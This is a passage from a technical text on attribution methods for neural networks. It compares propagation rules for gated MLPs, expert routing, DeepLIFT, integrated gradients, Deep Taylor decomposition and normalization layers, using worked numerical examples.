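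The usual reply is that the two neurons differ in sensitivity but contribute equally, because each currently adds −0.100 to the next layer and setting either output to zero would have the same effect. Arras and colleagues make the same distinction between gradients and methods that divide up the logit.

This reply is convincing for a neuron's input as a whole. It is weaker for the separate parts of that input, which are what an attribution to tokens is about. Let the input of 1 consist of a part of 0.9 and a part of 0.1, and remove one at a time:

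| Part removed | Drop in GELU's output | Identity rule | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.787 | 0.757 | 0.975 |
| 0.1 | 0.107 | 0.084 | 0.108 |
| Sum of the two rows | 0.894 | 0.841 | 1.083 |

The identity rule is closer for the large part of the input, and the gradient is almost exact for the small part. The identity rule follows the line from the origin to the current point on the curve, while the gradient follows the tangent at that point. Removing the small part moves the neuron only a short way along the curve, where the tangent is a good approximation. Removing the large part brings the neuron close to zero, where the line from the origin is accurate.

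So the slope also approximates contributions when they are small. In a language model, a neuron's input is a sum over thousands of coordinates, and a single token may account for little of it. But scores that are accurate for each small part separately do not add up to the effect of removing all the parts. If the input of 1 consisted of a hundred equal parts, the tangent would predict the effect of removing any one of them well, but the predictions would add up to about 1.083, while removing all hundred lowers the output by only 0.841. The identity rule's scores add up to the correct total, although each score misestimates the effect of removing that part alone.

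The same issue arises in *RelP*, which multiplies the frozen coefficient by the difference between a neuron's activations on two prompts. If GELU's input changes from 1 to 0.9, the output falls by 0.107. The frozen coefficient predicts a fall of 0.084, and the gradient predicts 0.108. If the input changes from 1 to −1, the output falls by 1.000, but the frozen coefficient predicts 1.683 and the gradient 2.167. The identity rule is not designed for arbitrary changes, although *RelP*'s coefficients predict the effect of patching whole MLP outputs much better than gradients do. DeepLIFT measures every activation against a reference, and its rule for activation functions matches the identity rule when the reference is zero.

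### Dividing the output of a gated unit

A unit of a gated MLP computes $y = \mathrm{SiLU}(g)\cdot u$, where $g$ and $u$ are two different linear functions of the same vector. Take $g = 2$ and $u = 3$. Since $\mathrm{SiLU}(2) = 1.76$, the output is 5.28. The ways of propagating it give, after rounding:

| Treatment | Score of $g$ | Score of $u$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 6.54 | 5.28 | 11.83 |
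| Identity rule for SiLU only | 5.28 | 5.28 | 10.57 |
| Half rule for the product only | 3.27 | 2.64 | 5.91 |
| Identity rule and half rule | 2.64 | 2.64 | 5.28 |
| Frozen gate | 0 | 5.28 | 5.28 |

The total of 11.83 contains two errors. The product counts the output twice, once for each factor, and the SiLU adds a surplus of 1.26 on top. The identity rule removes the surplus. The half rule removes the double counting by giving each factor half of the relevance. In code, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues freeze half of the output:

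$$\hat y = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{SiLU}(g)\,u + \tfrac12\,[\mathrm{SiLU}(g)\,u] .$$

Double counting can change the relevance ranking in a transformer because it doesn't scale all relevance by the same factor. The residual stream carries part of the relevance past each MLP, and that part isn't doubled. With the identity rule but no rule for the product, a route through ten gated MLPs is overweighted by a factor of $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ relative to a route around them.

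Freezing the gate also brings the total down to 5.28, but it gives the gate nothing. The consequences appear in the layer below. Let an input $i$ supply a fraction $p_i$ of $g$ and a fraction $q_i$ of $u$. It then receives

$$R_i = \tfrac12\,(p_i + q_i)\,R_y \quad\text{(half rule)}, \qquad\qquad R_i = q_i\,R_y \quad\text{(frozen gate)}.$$

The two rules agree if each input supplies the same fraction of $g$ as of $u$. They differ most when one input opens the gate and another provides the value. Suppose $g$ depends only on information that attention brought in from token A, and $u$ only on information from token B. The half rule gives 2.64 to each token, whereas freezing gives 5.28 to B and nothing to A. A score of zero for A is misleading, because removing either token would reduce the output to zero.

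The half rule also has a shortcoming, because its score of 2.64 is only half the effect of removing the token. No conserving rule can match the effects of both removals, since they add up to 10.57. The half rule does at least give the tokens similar scores when removing them has similar effects.

### Equal division from Shapley values

Achtibat and colleagues derive the half rule as the two-factor case of a uniform rule, which gives each of $N$ multiplied activations $R_y/N$. One derivation uses Shapley values. It starts with all factors at zero, restores them one at a time, and credits each factor with the resulting change in the product. A factor's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders.

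For a product the calculation is short. As long as any factor is still zero, the product is zero, so the whole output appears when the last factor returns. Of the $N!$ possible orders, $(N-1)!$ put a given factor last, and its Shapley value is therefore

$$\frac{(N-1)!}{N!}\,\prod_{k=1}^{N} x_k \;=\; \frac1N\,\prod_{k=1}^{N} x_k .$$

With two factors, $u$ gets the full 5.28 if it is restored after the gate and nothing if it is restored before, for an average of 2.64. The sizes of the factors don't affect the split. Factors of 100 and 0.01 receive equal shares of their product, because the product is zero when either is missing.

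The other derivation starts from gradient × input, which assigns each factor in a product of $N$ factors the full output $y$, for a total of $N y$. A linear approximation with these slopes therefore needs a constant term of $-(N-1)\,y$. Spreading this constant equally over the factors leaves $y/N$ for each. Leaving it out of the denominator and dividing the relevance in proportion to the scores also gives $y/N$, since the scores are equal. These two ways of handling the constant agree here, although they gave different results for linear layers with biases.

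The Shapley argument assumes that $u$ and the gate both start at zero. If the gate instead starts at its actual value of 1.76, only $u$ changes, and $u$ receives all 5.28, just as it does when the gate is frozen. Freezing treats the gate's state as given and assigns relevance only to what passed through it, while the half rule also assigns relevance to what opened the gate. The half rule is therefore appropriate for tracing a logit back to all the tokens behind it, because the gate's state also comes from the prompt.

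### Gates in LSTMs and Mamba

Researchers met this choice before transformers, in the LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word and stores information in memory cells. Its gates are sigmoids between 0 and 1 that multiply a signal, usually the output of a tanh. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, compare four conserving rules for this product. The signal-take-all rule gives the gate nothing, on the grounds that gates control the flow of information but are not information themselves. It is the same as freezing the gate. A proportional rule, which *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019) traces to Ding and colleagues, divides the relevance according to the values of gate and signal before their nonlinearities:

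$$R_g = \frac{z_g}{z_g + z_s}\,R_y, \qquad R_s = \frac{z_s}{z_g + z_s}\,R_y .$$

This rule is fragile because the values can cancel. With $z_g = 2$ and $z_s = -1.9$, the shares are 20 and −19 times the relevance. The third rule in the comparison avoids this by using absolute values, and the fourth is the half rule.

The half rule comes from *RUDDER* (2018), a reinforcement learning method that redistributes a delayed reward over the steps that led to it. *RUDDER* warns that giving gates no relevance can lead to inconsistencies, because the network may still use them. It also modifies the LSTM, for example by keeping the forget gate at 1 and making the cell input positive, so its half rule was not meant for a standard LSTM.

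The half rule failed on a standard LSTM. The 2019 comparison used a network that sorts film reviews into five sentiment classes and tested it on 1,849 sentences of at least ten words. For correctly classified sentences, the researchers deleted up to five words in order of decreasing relevance and recorded how quickly accuracy fell. For misclassified sentences, they deleted the least relevant words first and recorded how quickly accuracy rose. Signal-take-all was among the best methods for finding words that support a class, performing as well as measuring the effect of removing each word. The half rule and the two proportional rules performed almost the same as deleting words at random.

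All four rules conserve relevance, so the difference comes from how they divide it. The result seems to contradict the case for the half rule in gated MLPs, probably because a sigmoid equals 0.5 at zero, while a SiLU equals 0. With $g = 2$ and $u = 3$, a sigmoid gate and a linear signal give $\sigma(2)\cdot 3 = 2.64$. If $g$ is zero, the output is still $\sigma(0)\cdot 3 = 1.5$. The Shapley values with both inputs starting from zero are then 0.57 for $g$ and 2.07 for $u$, so 78% goes to the signal, and equal division gives the gate far too much. In a SwiGLU unit, the output is zero if either input is zero, so the Shapley values are equal.

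Arras and colleagues justify signal-take-all by approximating the gated product linearly around the nearest point where it is zero. A sigmoid gate is never zero, so the signal must be zero at that point, and the gate's term in the approximation vanishes. But $\mathrm{SiLU}(g)\cdot u$ is also zero at $g = 0$. From $g = 2$ and $u = 3$, the nearest zero is at $g = 0$, and the same argument would assign $u$ no relevance. The argument therefore cannot justify freezing the gate in a SwiGLU unit.

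Mamba's gate is of the SwiGLU kind. Each block multiplies the output of its recurrent component by a SiLU of a linear map of the input. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested three treatments of this product on SST-2, a set of film reviews, and on ImageNet photographs. Higher scores mean that removing the most relevant parts of the input lowers the logit faster than removing the least relevant ones:

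| Treatment of the product | Conserves relevance | SST-2 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half rule | yes | 1.978 | 4.715 |
| Ordinary gradient | no, doubles it | 1.721 | 4.022 |
| Frozen gate | yes | 1.577 | 3.592 |

The ordinary gradient doubles the relevance at every gate, yet it gives better attributions than freezing the gate, which conserves relevance. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues explain the half rule's advantage by the direction of the gradient. Halving shrinks the gradients of both factors equally, which preserves their proportions, while freezing removes one of them. On this evidence, omitting the gate's relevance is worse than counting the product's relevance twice, and the half rule avoids both errors.

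The identity rule mattered much less in these tests. With an ordinary gradient for the SiLU and all other rules in place, the scores were 1.943 and 4.618, about 2% below the full method. This fits the calculation above, in which the activation function's error rescales whole neurons without changing how each one ranks its inputs. The rule may still matter for scores of individual neurons, where the error can reverse a sign. Removing the rule for Mamba's recurrent component had by far the largest effect, lowering the scores to 0.577 and 0.144.

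### The ablation in language models

For transformers, the most direct evidence on gated MLPs is an ablation by Achtibat and colleagues. They started with CP-LRP (conservative propagation), the rule set of Ali and colleagues, and replaced its rules with those of AttnLRP, one layer type after another. Ali and colleagues had not discussed gated MLPs, so Achtibat and colleagues extended the logic of CP-LRP's attention rule and froze the SiLU output. The second step of the ablation therefore replaces a frozen gate with the half rule and applies the identity rule to the SiLU, which now receives relevance.

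| Rules in use | LLaMA 2-7B, IMDB | LLaMA 2-7B, Wikipedia | Mixtral 8x7b, SQuAD v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP everywhere | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 (0.40) |
| AttnLRP in attention | 2.09 | 9.49 | 0.70 (0.53) |
| AttnLRP also in gated MLPs | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.78 (0.57) |
| AttnLRP also in expert routing | none | none | 0.96 (0.72) |

The scores for LLaMA 2-7B come from a token-removal test on IMDB film reviews and on next-word prediction for Wikipedia articles. For Mixtral, the first number is the share of questions for which the most relevant token lies in the annotated answer. The number in parentheses measures the overlap between the answer and all tokens with positive relevance.

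Changing only the rule for gated MLPs raises the score from 2.09 to 2.50 on IMDB (20%) and from 9.49 to 10.93 on Wikipedia (15%). These gains are several times the standard errors that Achtibat and colleagues report for the final scores (0.05 and 0.13), and they make up about half of AttnLRP's total improvement over CP-LRP on this model. On Mixtral, the same change raises accuracy from 0.70 to 0.78 and overlap from 0.53 to 0.57.

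Both rules conserve relevance at the gated unit, so the gain must come from how they divide it. As with Mamba, attributions improve when the inputs that open a gate receive a share of the relevance.

The ablation does not isolate the effect of the MLP rule, because Achtibat and colleagues changed the attention rules first. They also compared only two ways of dividing the relevance, so the table does not show that one half is the best share for the gate. A third or two thirds would conserve relevance equally well. The case for exactly one half depends on the symmetry of the Shapley argument.

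The rules for MLPs and attention can be chosen separately. *RelP*, for example, lists the identity rule for GELU and SiLU and the half rule for gated MLPs, and it freezes the attention weights as Ali and colleagues do.

### Routing in mixture-of-experts models

Mixtral has one more product in its MLP layers. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which replaces the single MLP in each block with several, called experts, and a small router that selects a few of them for each token. With $W_r$ for the router's weights, the layer computes

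$$y = \sum_i p_i\,\mathrm{MLP}_i(x), \qquad p = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{TopK}(W_r\,x)\big),$$

where TopK keeps only the highest router scores. Each selected expert's output is multiplied by a weight that depends on the input, so the router acts as a gate for a whole MLP.

Suppose two experts have router scores of 2 and 1, which give them weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and their unweighted outputs would add 3 and 1 to the logit. The layer then contributes 2.46. The baseline freezes the weights, so the experts receive relevance of 2.19 and 0.27. The half rule gives them 1.10 and 0.13 and sends the other half, 1.23, to the router's weights. AttnLRP then propagates this half through the softmax with ordinary gradient × input, which gives the two router scores 0.39 and −0.20. The remaining 1.03 stays with a constant term that represents the softmax's output for equal scores.

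In this example, 42% of the layer's relevance never reaches the token representations below, whereas freezing the router conserves all of it. Nevertheless, replacing the frozen router with the AttnLRP routing rules raised Mixtral's accuracy from 0.78 to 0.96 and the overlap from 0.57 to 0.72, more than twice the gain from the gated MLPs. The annotated answers are an imperfect standard, since a model may also rely on other parts of the passage, but an improvement this large is hard to reconcile with the idea that stricter conservation always gives better attributions.

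Neither treatment covers the selection of experts. An expert whose router score falls just below the cutoff contributes nothing to the output and receives no relevance, even if a slight change to the prompt would get it selected.

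## Measuring contributions from a reference: DeepLIFT and Deep Taylor decomposition

The identity rule compares a neuron's current activation with zero, whereas DeepLIFT (Deep Learning Important FeaTures) lets the user choose another point of comparison. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) presents DeepLIFT as a way to explain why a network's output on one input differs from its output on a reference, a second input that represents a neutral or contrasting case.

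### Multipliers and the Rescale rule

DeepLIFT runs the network on both the input and the reference and stores the activations from each run. Write $x^0$ for a neuron's activation on the reference and $\Delta x = x - x^0$ for the difference. If neurons $x_1, \dots, x_n$ determine a later neuron $y$, their contributions $C_i$ must satisfy

$$\sum_i C_i = \Delta y .$$

Shrikumar and colleagues call this property summation-to-delta. It is conservation applied to differences instead of activations.

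The multiplier $m_i = C_i/\Delta x_i$ is the contribution per unit of difference. Multipliers follow a chain rule, as derivatives do, so a single backward pass gives the multiplier from every input to the logit. An input's score is its multiplier times $\Delta x_i$.

For a linear layer, the multipliers are the weights. The bias is the same in both runs and cancels, so it never receives a contribution. For an activation function $y = g(x)$, the single input must account for all of $\Delta y$, which gives the Rescale rule:

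$$m = \frac{\Delta y}{\Delta x} = \frac{g(x) - g(x^0)}{x - x^0}.$$

This is the slope of the straight line between two points on the curve. With a zero reference, GELU's multiplier is $x\,\Phi(x)/x = \Phi(x)$, which is the identity rule. Other references give quite different multipliers for the same neuron at $x = 1$:

| Reference $x^0$ | $\mathrm{GELU}(x^0)$ | $\Delta y$ | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
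| −3 | −0.004 | 0.845 | 0.211 |
| −1 | −0.159 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.841 | 0.841 |
| 0.9 | 0.734 | 0.107 | 1.070 |

As the reference approaches 1, the multiplier approaches the gradient, 1.083. With a reference of −1, it is less than half that. Unlike the frozen gate and the gradient, the Rescale rule gives the exact change in output between the reference and the input, because DeepLIFT has run the network at both points.

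A reference can also reveal contributions that other methods miss. Shrikumar and colleagues use a network equivalent to $f = 1 - h$ with $h = \max(0,\, 1 - x_1 - x_2)$. At $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ the output is 1, but both gradients are zero, and removing either input alone changes nothing. LRP assigns the whole output to the bias, since $h$ is zero. Moving from a reference of $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$ lowers the ReLU's input from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0. DeepLIFT's multiplier is the ratio of these changes, 0.5, so each input receives a contribution of 0.5.

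In this network, the bias gives $h$ a reference of 1 even when the input is zero. *On the interpretability of neural network decoders* (2025) accordingly limits the equivalence of DeepLIFT and LRP to ReLU networks with constrained biases in which all references are zero. A language model with RMSNorm and without biases or learned position vectors comes close to that case. If all its embeddings are zero, all its activations are zero except the attention weights, which are uniform because all the scores are equal. The Rescale rule and the identity rule then coincide in every MLP.

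### The RevealCancel rule

The Rescale rule applies the same multiplier to every part of a neuron's input, including parts that cancel each other. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network that computes the smaller of two numbers as $x_1 - \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2)$. With zero references, Rescale assigns the whole output to the smaller number, although both determine the result.

Their alternative, RevealCancel, separates the positive contributions to a neuron's input, $\Delta x^+$, from the negative ones, $\Delta x^-$. It then averages the effect of adding the positive part before and after the negative part:

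$$\Delta y^+ = \tfrac12\big[g(x^0 + \Delta x^+) - g(x^0)\big] + \tfrac12\big[g(x^0 + \Delta x^+ + \Delta x^-) - g(x^0 + \Delta x^-)\big].$$

The formula for $\Delta y^-$ swaps the signs. $\Delta y^+$ and $\Delta y^-$ are the Shapley values of the two groups, and the rule divides each group's share among its members in proportion to their contributions. In the network that computes the smaller of its two inputs, each input receives half of the output.

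For a GELU whose input of 1 is the sum of 3 and −2, Rescale with a zero reference assigns 2.52 and −1.68, and RevealCancel assigns 1.94 and −1.10. Both pairs sum to the output, 0.841. RevealCancel can produce large scores when cancellation is strong. For example, if the input of −1 is the sum of 30 and −31, the output is only −0.159, but RevealCancel assigns 14.9 and −15.1 to the two parts. Rescale assigns them 4.8 and −4.9.

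Shrikumar and colleagues found that the better rule depended on the layer. On handwritten digits, they erased up to 20% of an image's pixels to change the predicted digit, and RevealCancel chose which pixels to erase better than Rescale, gradient × input or integrated gradients. On simulated DNA, RevealCancel worked best when they used it only in the fully connected layer and Rescale in the convolutional layers. They suspect that the inputs to inactive convolutional neurons are mostly noise, which RevealCancel passes on.

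Both networks were small convolutional classifiers, so these results do not show which rule suits a transformer's MLPs. The ablation of gated MLPs in LLaMA 2 and Mixtral is more relevant, but it tests only rules that correspond to zero references.

### Products, normalization and softmax

Summation-to-delta determines the rule for an activation function, but not for an operation with several inputs. For a product $y = ab$, Captum, an attribution library for PyTorch, uses a symmetric division:

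$$C_a = \Delta a\;\frac{b + b^0}{2}, \qquad C_b = \Delta b\;\frac{a + a^0}{2}.$$

These are again Shapley values. With zero references, both equal $ab/2$, which is the half rule. With other references, the factors can receive unequal shares. For example, if the SwiGLU unit has $g = 2$ and $u = 3$, with reference values $g^0 = -1$ and $u^0 = 1$, the output rises from −0.27 to 5.28, a difference of 5.55. The gate receives 4.06 and $u$ receives 1.49, because the gate changed from almost closed to open while $u$ was positive throughout.

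*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) generalizes this approach as Deep SHAP, which computes Shapley values for each small component, converts them into multipliers and chains these through the network. These Shapley values have exact formulas for linear layers, max-pooling and activation functions with one input. However, chaining the multipliers does not give the whole network's Shapley values, and *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes both DeepLIFT's and Deep SHAP's estimates as biased.

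For normalization, this bias can be very large. Suppose a model computes RMSNorm in elementary steps: square the inputs, average the squares, add $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$, take the inverse square root and multiply the inputs by the result. For $x = (3, 4)$ the scale factor is 0.283, but for a zero reference it is $1/\sqrt{\epsilon} = 316$. The product rule averages the two. The first output is 0.85, but the chained rules assign the two inputs contributions of about 304 and −303. The Shapley values of RMSNorm as a single operation are 1.13 and −0.28. Both pairs satisfy summation-to-delta, so checking the total would not reveal the difference.

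The softmax presents a similar choice between treating the operation as a whole and splitting it up. Let the attention scores be 2, 1 and 0, with a reference of zero for each. The first token's weight rises from 0.333 to 0.665, and the table shows what each score contributes to that rise of 0.332:

| Treatment | Score of 2 | Score of 1 | Score of 0 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values of the softmax | 0.453 | −0.122 | 0 | 0.332 |
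| Exponential, sum and division | 0.548 | −0.216 | 0 | 0.332 |
| Captum, softmax as a function call | 0 | 0.140 | 0 | 0.140 |
| Captum, softmax as a module | 0.332 | 0 | 0 | 0.332 |

Captum splits a softmax function call into an exponential, a sum and a division, but first subtracts the largest score for numerical stability. This changes the scores from 2, 1 and 0 to 0, −1 and −2, while the reference stays at zero. Captum then applies the Rescale ratio to this subtraction at each position separately. The ratio for the highest score is 0/2, which sets its contribution to zero. The ratio for the middle score is −1/1, which reverses the sign of its contribution. The lowest score started out equal to its reference, so its part of the total is lost.

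For a softmax defined as a module, Captum divides the difference in each weight by the difference in the score at the same position. This leaves out the effect of the other tokens' scores on that weight. The second token's weight falls from 0.333 to 0.245 although its score rose, so Captum assigns the score a negative contribution to that weight.

Captum uses the ordinary gradient for operations outside its list, including SiLU and layer normalization when the model calls them as single functions. With zero references, a SwiGLU unit that calls SiLU this way gets the half rule without the identity rule, and the scores sum to 5.91 instead of 5.28. If the code computes SiLU as $x$ times a sigmoid, Captum's rules for those two steps give the correct 5.28. Two models that compute the same function can therefore receive different attributions because their code is written differently. PyHealth,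 a library for medical models, likewise applies the Rescale rule only to elementwise activation functions and uses ordinary gradients elsewhere.

When a rule of this kind is missing, the contributions often add up to the wrong total. tangermeme's *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations* shows this with a model of DNA binding whose final layer multiplies logits by their softmax. The software treated that layer as linear, and the totals were off by 0.66 to 1.40. Registering the multiplication as nonlinear reduced the errors to about $10^{-7}$.

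### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients also measures contributions from a reference, but it uses ordinary derivatives of the whole network. It averages the gradient along the straight line from the reference to the input:

$$R_i = (x_i - x_i^0)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x^0 + \alpha\,(x - x^0)\big)\,d\alpha .$$

These scores add up to $f(x) - f(x^0)$ by the fundamental theorem of calculus. No operation needs its own rule, and rewriting the same function in different code cannot change them.

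For a single activation function, the integral equals $\Delta y$, as under the Rescale rule. For a single product, it gives the same symmetric division as above, because the average of $b$ along the line is $(b + b^0)/2$. The methods give different results when operations follow one another. In the SwiGLU unit with $g = 2$, $u = 3$ and zero references, integrated gradients assigns 2.94 to $g$ and 2.34 to $u$, while the half rule and identity rule assign 2.64 to each. The SiLU rises slowly at first and stays below half its final value for much of the path, so $u$ receives less.

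In practice, one approximates the integral with gradients at several points, each of which takes a forward and a backward pass. A zero reference makes this difficult in a transformer because RMSNorm rescales almost any vector to full size. For $(3, 4)$ and $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$, half of the change in RMSNorm's output occurs in the first 0.05% of the path. Fifty evenly spaced points would capture less than 2% of the total change. Smaller vectors spread the change over more of the path, but the completeness check is essential here. Achtibat and colleagues also report that integrated gradients still produced noisy attributions in large transformers.

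### Choosing a reference for text

A black image is an obvious reference for white digits on a black background, but text has no obvious equivalent. The choice of reference can change which token ranks first, and Shrikumar and colleagues advise making it by asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?"

Suppose a GELU neuron reads the prompt "The film was good" and receives 0.8 from "film" and 0.2 from "good". Let a padding token, which normally fills unused positions in a batch of texts, supply −0.5 at either position, and let "bad" supply −1.8 in place of "good". The other words supply nothing. The Rescale rule then gives:

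| Reference | Neuron's reference input | "film" | "good" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero embeddings | 0 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.84 |
| Padding tokens | −1 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| "The film was bad" | −1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The advantage of a zero embedding is that, in a bias-free model with RMSNorm, the logits on the reference are all zero, so the scores explain the logit itself, as in LRP. But no token has this embedding, and normalization behaves worst at the zero vector.

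Padding tokens have actual embeddings, so using them as the reference avoids division by a vanishing norm. However, models usually ignore padding during training, so the padding embedding may be arbitrary, and so may the logit on a prompt made only of padding. The scores explain the difference between that logit and the logit on the actual prompt.

Using a contrasting prompt as the reference gives the most specific explanation, in this case of why the model treats "good" differently from "bad". The two prompts must line up token by token. Every token they share gets a score of exactly zero because its embedding doesn't change. That score is correct for the contrast, but it doesn't mean that the neuron ignores "film". Contrasting prompts are most useful for scoring internal activations, which can differ even at shared tokens, and *RelP* uses them in this way.

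Averaging over several references avoids dependence on a single one. Shrikumar and colleagues did this for DNA by using shuffled versions of each sequence as references, and the tokens of a prompt could be shuffled in the same way. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) points out that one should average the scores rather than the references. For a GELU at $x = 1$, references of −2 and 2 give contributions of 0.887 and −1.113, which average −0.113, while the average reference, zero, gives a contribution of 0.841. Sarpong and Commey list sensitivity to the reference among common failure modes of attribution and recommend that studies report which reference they used.

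### Deep Taylor decomposition

Deep Taylor decomposition also uses reference points, but it allows a different one for every neuron. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* introduced it as a theoretical basis for LRP's rules. The method approximates each neuron's relevance by a first-order Taylor expansion around a root point, a nearby input at which the relevance is zero. The terms of the expansion are the amounts of relevance passed to the layer below.

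For a bias-free neuron with a positive output, one can find a root point by starting at the input $x$ and moving along some direction $v$ until the output reaches zero. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, restate the resulting rule, which in the notation used here is

$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{w_{ij}\,v_i}{\sum_k w_{kj}\,v_k}\,R_j .$$

Each direction yields a different rule. For the neuron from the linear-layer example, with inputs $(1, 2, 1)$, weights $(3, 1, -1)$ and output 4, and with relevance equal to the output:

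| Direction $v$ | Root point | Messages | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The input | (0, 0, 0) | 3, 2, −1 | 0-rule |
| The input, only where weights are positive | (0.2, 0.4, 1) | 2.4, 1.6, 0 | $z^+$-rule |
| The weights | (−0.09, 1.64, 1.36) | 3.27, 0.36, 0.36 | $w^2$-rule |

Each row is correct for its own root point. For example, lowering the first input from 1 to 0.2 lowers the output by 2.4. But the layer's other neuron, with weights $(-1, 2, -1)$, has its $z^+$-rule root point at $(1, 1, 1)$. Adding the messages from both neurons mixes comparisons with two different inputs, so the sum does not describe a change to either input. DeepLIFT avoids this because all its reference activations come from one forward pass.

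Sixt and Landgraf argue that the theory of deep Taylor decomposition does not justify any particular rule. In a ReLU network, the expansion is exact only if the root point $\tilde x$ lies in the same linear region as the input $x$, where the gradient is constant. Sixt and Landgraf prove that if the root points do not vary with the input within that region, the whole recursion reduces to a form of gradient × input, with $x - \tilde x$ in place of $x$. If the root points vary, their derivatives enter the scores. The theory does not limit these derivatives, so suitable root points can justify any explanation.

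Sixt and Landgraf also tested 1,000 random inputs on an untrained three-layer network. For the γ-rule with γ = 1, only 38.7% of the root points had the same gradient as the input, which is a necessary condition for lying in the same linear region. This test shows that the standard rules can violate the theory's assumption, but it doesn't measure how often they do so in trained models. GELU and SiLU have no linear regions, so this problem doesn't arise in the same form, but Sixt and Landgraf show that with such smooth functions, each additional layer adds a higher-order derivative to the recursion.

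The criticism affects some transformer rules more than others. With one input, the fraction in the formula above is always 1, so the identity rule holds for any root point, but with several inputs the choice of root point matters. Achtibat and colleagues work within the Deep Taylor framework and obtain their softmax rule, with its constant term, by expanding around the actual input instead of a root point. Ali and colleagues reject such a constant term because it breaks conservation. Because the framework permits many expansion points, choosing between Achtibat and colleagues' softmax rule and frozen attention weights requires tests on models.

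## Layer normalization and the loss of relevance

Gradient × input counts a product of two activations twice, but it loses almost all the relevance at a normalization layer. In a pre-norm transformer, LayerNorm or RMSNorm comes before every attention layer, every MLP and the unembedding matrix, so this loss of relevance affects every path from the logit back to the tokens.

### Why the scores cancel

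Doubling every coordinate of RMSNorm's input $x$ also doubles its root mean square, so the output stays the same. A small step along $x$ therefore leaves the logit unchanged, so the gradient is orthogonal to $x$. The gradient × input scores sum to the dot product of $x$ with this gradient, which is zero. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda compares normalization to projecting a point in the plane onto the unit circle. The projection changes when the point moves sideways but not when it moves along its radius.

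The constant $\epsilon$ under the root keeps the sum from being exactly zero. Write $y$ for the normalized vector before $\gamma$ and $\beta$, and $s$ for the divisor. *Understanding and Improving Layer Normalization* (2019) gives the Jacobian of LayerNorm as

$$J = \frac1s\left(I - \frac{\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top}{d} - \frac{y\,y^\top}{d}\right).$$

The first subtracted term comes from the mean and the second from the divisor. RMSNorm has only the second. Multiplying $J$ by $x$ gives $y\,\epsilon/(\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x])$, and the chain rule then yields

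$$\sum_i R(x_i) = x^\top J^\top \nabla_y f = \frac{\epsilon}{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}\,\sum_i R(y_i).$$

This is Proposition 3.2 of Ali and colleagues, who call the effect relevance collapse. They treat the two steps of LayerNorm separately and prove that subtracting the mean conserves relevance, so the whole loss comes from the division. With a variance of 1 and $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$, about one part in 100,000 of the relevance remains. For RMSNorm, the mean square replaces the variance.

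Only the sum vanishes, and the individual scores can still be large. Take RMSNorm with $x = (7, 5, 1)$, whose root mean square is exactly 5, so that $y = (1.4,\, 1,\, 0.2)$. Let the logit be $f = 2y_1 - y_2 + y_3 = 2$, and ignore $\epsilon$:

| | $x_1 = 7$ | $x_2 = 5$ | $x_3 = 1$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 1.49 | −1.67 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Frozen scale | 2.80 | −1.00 | 0.20 | 2.00 |
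| Drop in $f$ when set to zero | 3.36 | −1.67 | 0.19 | 1.87 |

With $w_i$ for the weight of $y_i$ in the logit, the first row follows the formula

$$R_i = w_i y_i - f\,\frac{x_i^2}{\sum_k x_k^2}.$$

The first term is the coordinate's contribution at the current scale. The second is a deduction for how much the coordinate increases the divisor, and these deductions always add up to the logit. The first coordinate accounts for 65% of the squared length, so its score falls by 65% of the logit of 2, from 2.80 to 1.49.

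Neither method matches the effects of all three removals. Gradient × input is almost exact for the second coordinate, whose removal takes away a negative term and also enlarges the remaining terms. For the first coordinate, it gives less than half the effect of removal, and the frozen scale is closer.

### The total at the embeddings

In a pre-norm transformer, the relevance scores at the last normalization can be large and of both signs, so the model doesn't lose all its relevance there. The cancellation becomes more confusing as the scores pass down the residual stream.

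Let $T(v) = v^\top \nabla_v f$ be the total gradient × input score of a vector $v$. At one position, a branch (an attention layer or an MLP) reads $\mathrm{Norm}(x)$ and adds its output $b$ to the stream, giving $h = x + b$. The stream $x$ affects the logit directly through $h$ and also through the branch, but the route through the branch adds nothing to $T(x)$, because rescaling $x$ doesn't change $\mathrm{Norm}(x)$. Therefore

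$$T(x) = x^\top \nabla_h f = (h - b)^\top \nabla_h f = T(h) - T(b).$$

The same holds when attention at later positions also reads $x$, since it reads the same normalized vector. Applying the equation to every branch, from the last down to the first, gives

$$T(x^{0}) = T(x^{\text{final}}) - \sum_l T(b_l) \approx -\sum_l T(b_l).$$

The total score of a token's embedding is thus the negative of the total score of everything the branches added at that token's position. This score measures how the logit would change if the embedding grew while the branch outputs stayed the same size.

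A model with one token, one branch and a two-coordinate stream illustrates this. The embedding is $(3, 0)$. The branch reads it through RMSNorm and adds $(0, 4)$, so the final stream is $(3, 4)$. If the logit is the second coordinate after the last RMSNorm, it is 1.13. The only token's score should therefore also be 1.13, but gradient × input gives −0.41. The score is negative because a larger embedding would increase the last RMSNorm's divisor without changing the branch output, which would lower the logit. If the branch added $(0, -4)$ instead, the logit would be −1.13 and the token's score +0.41.

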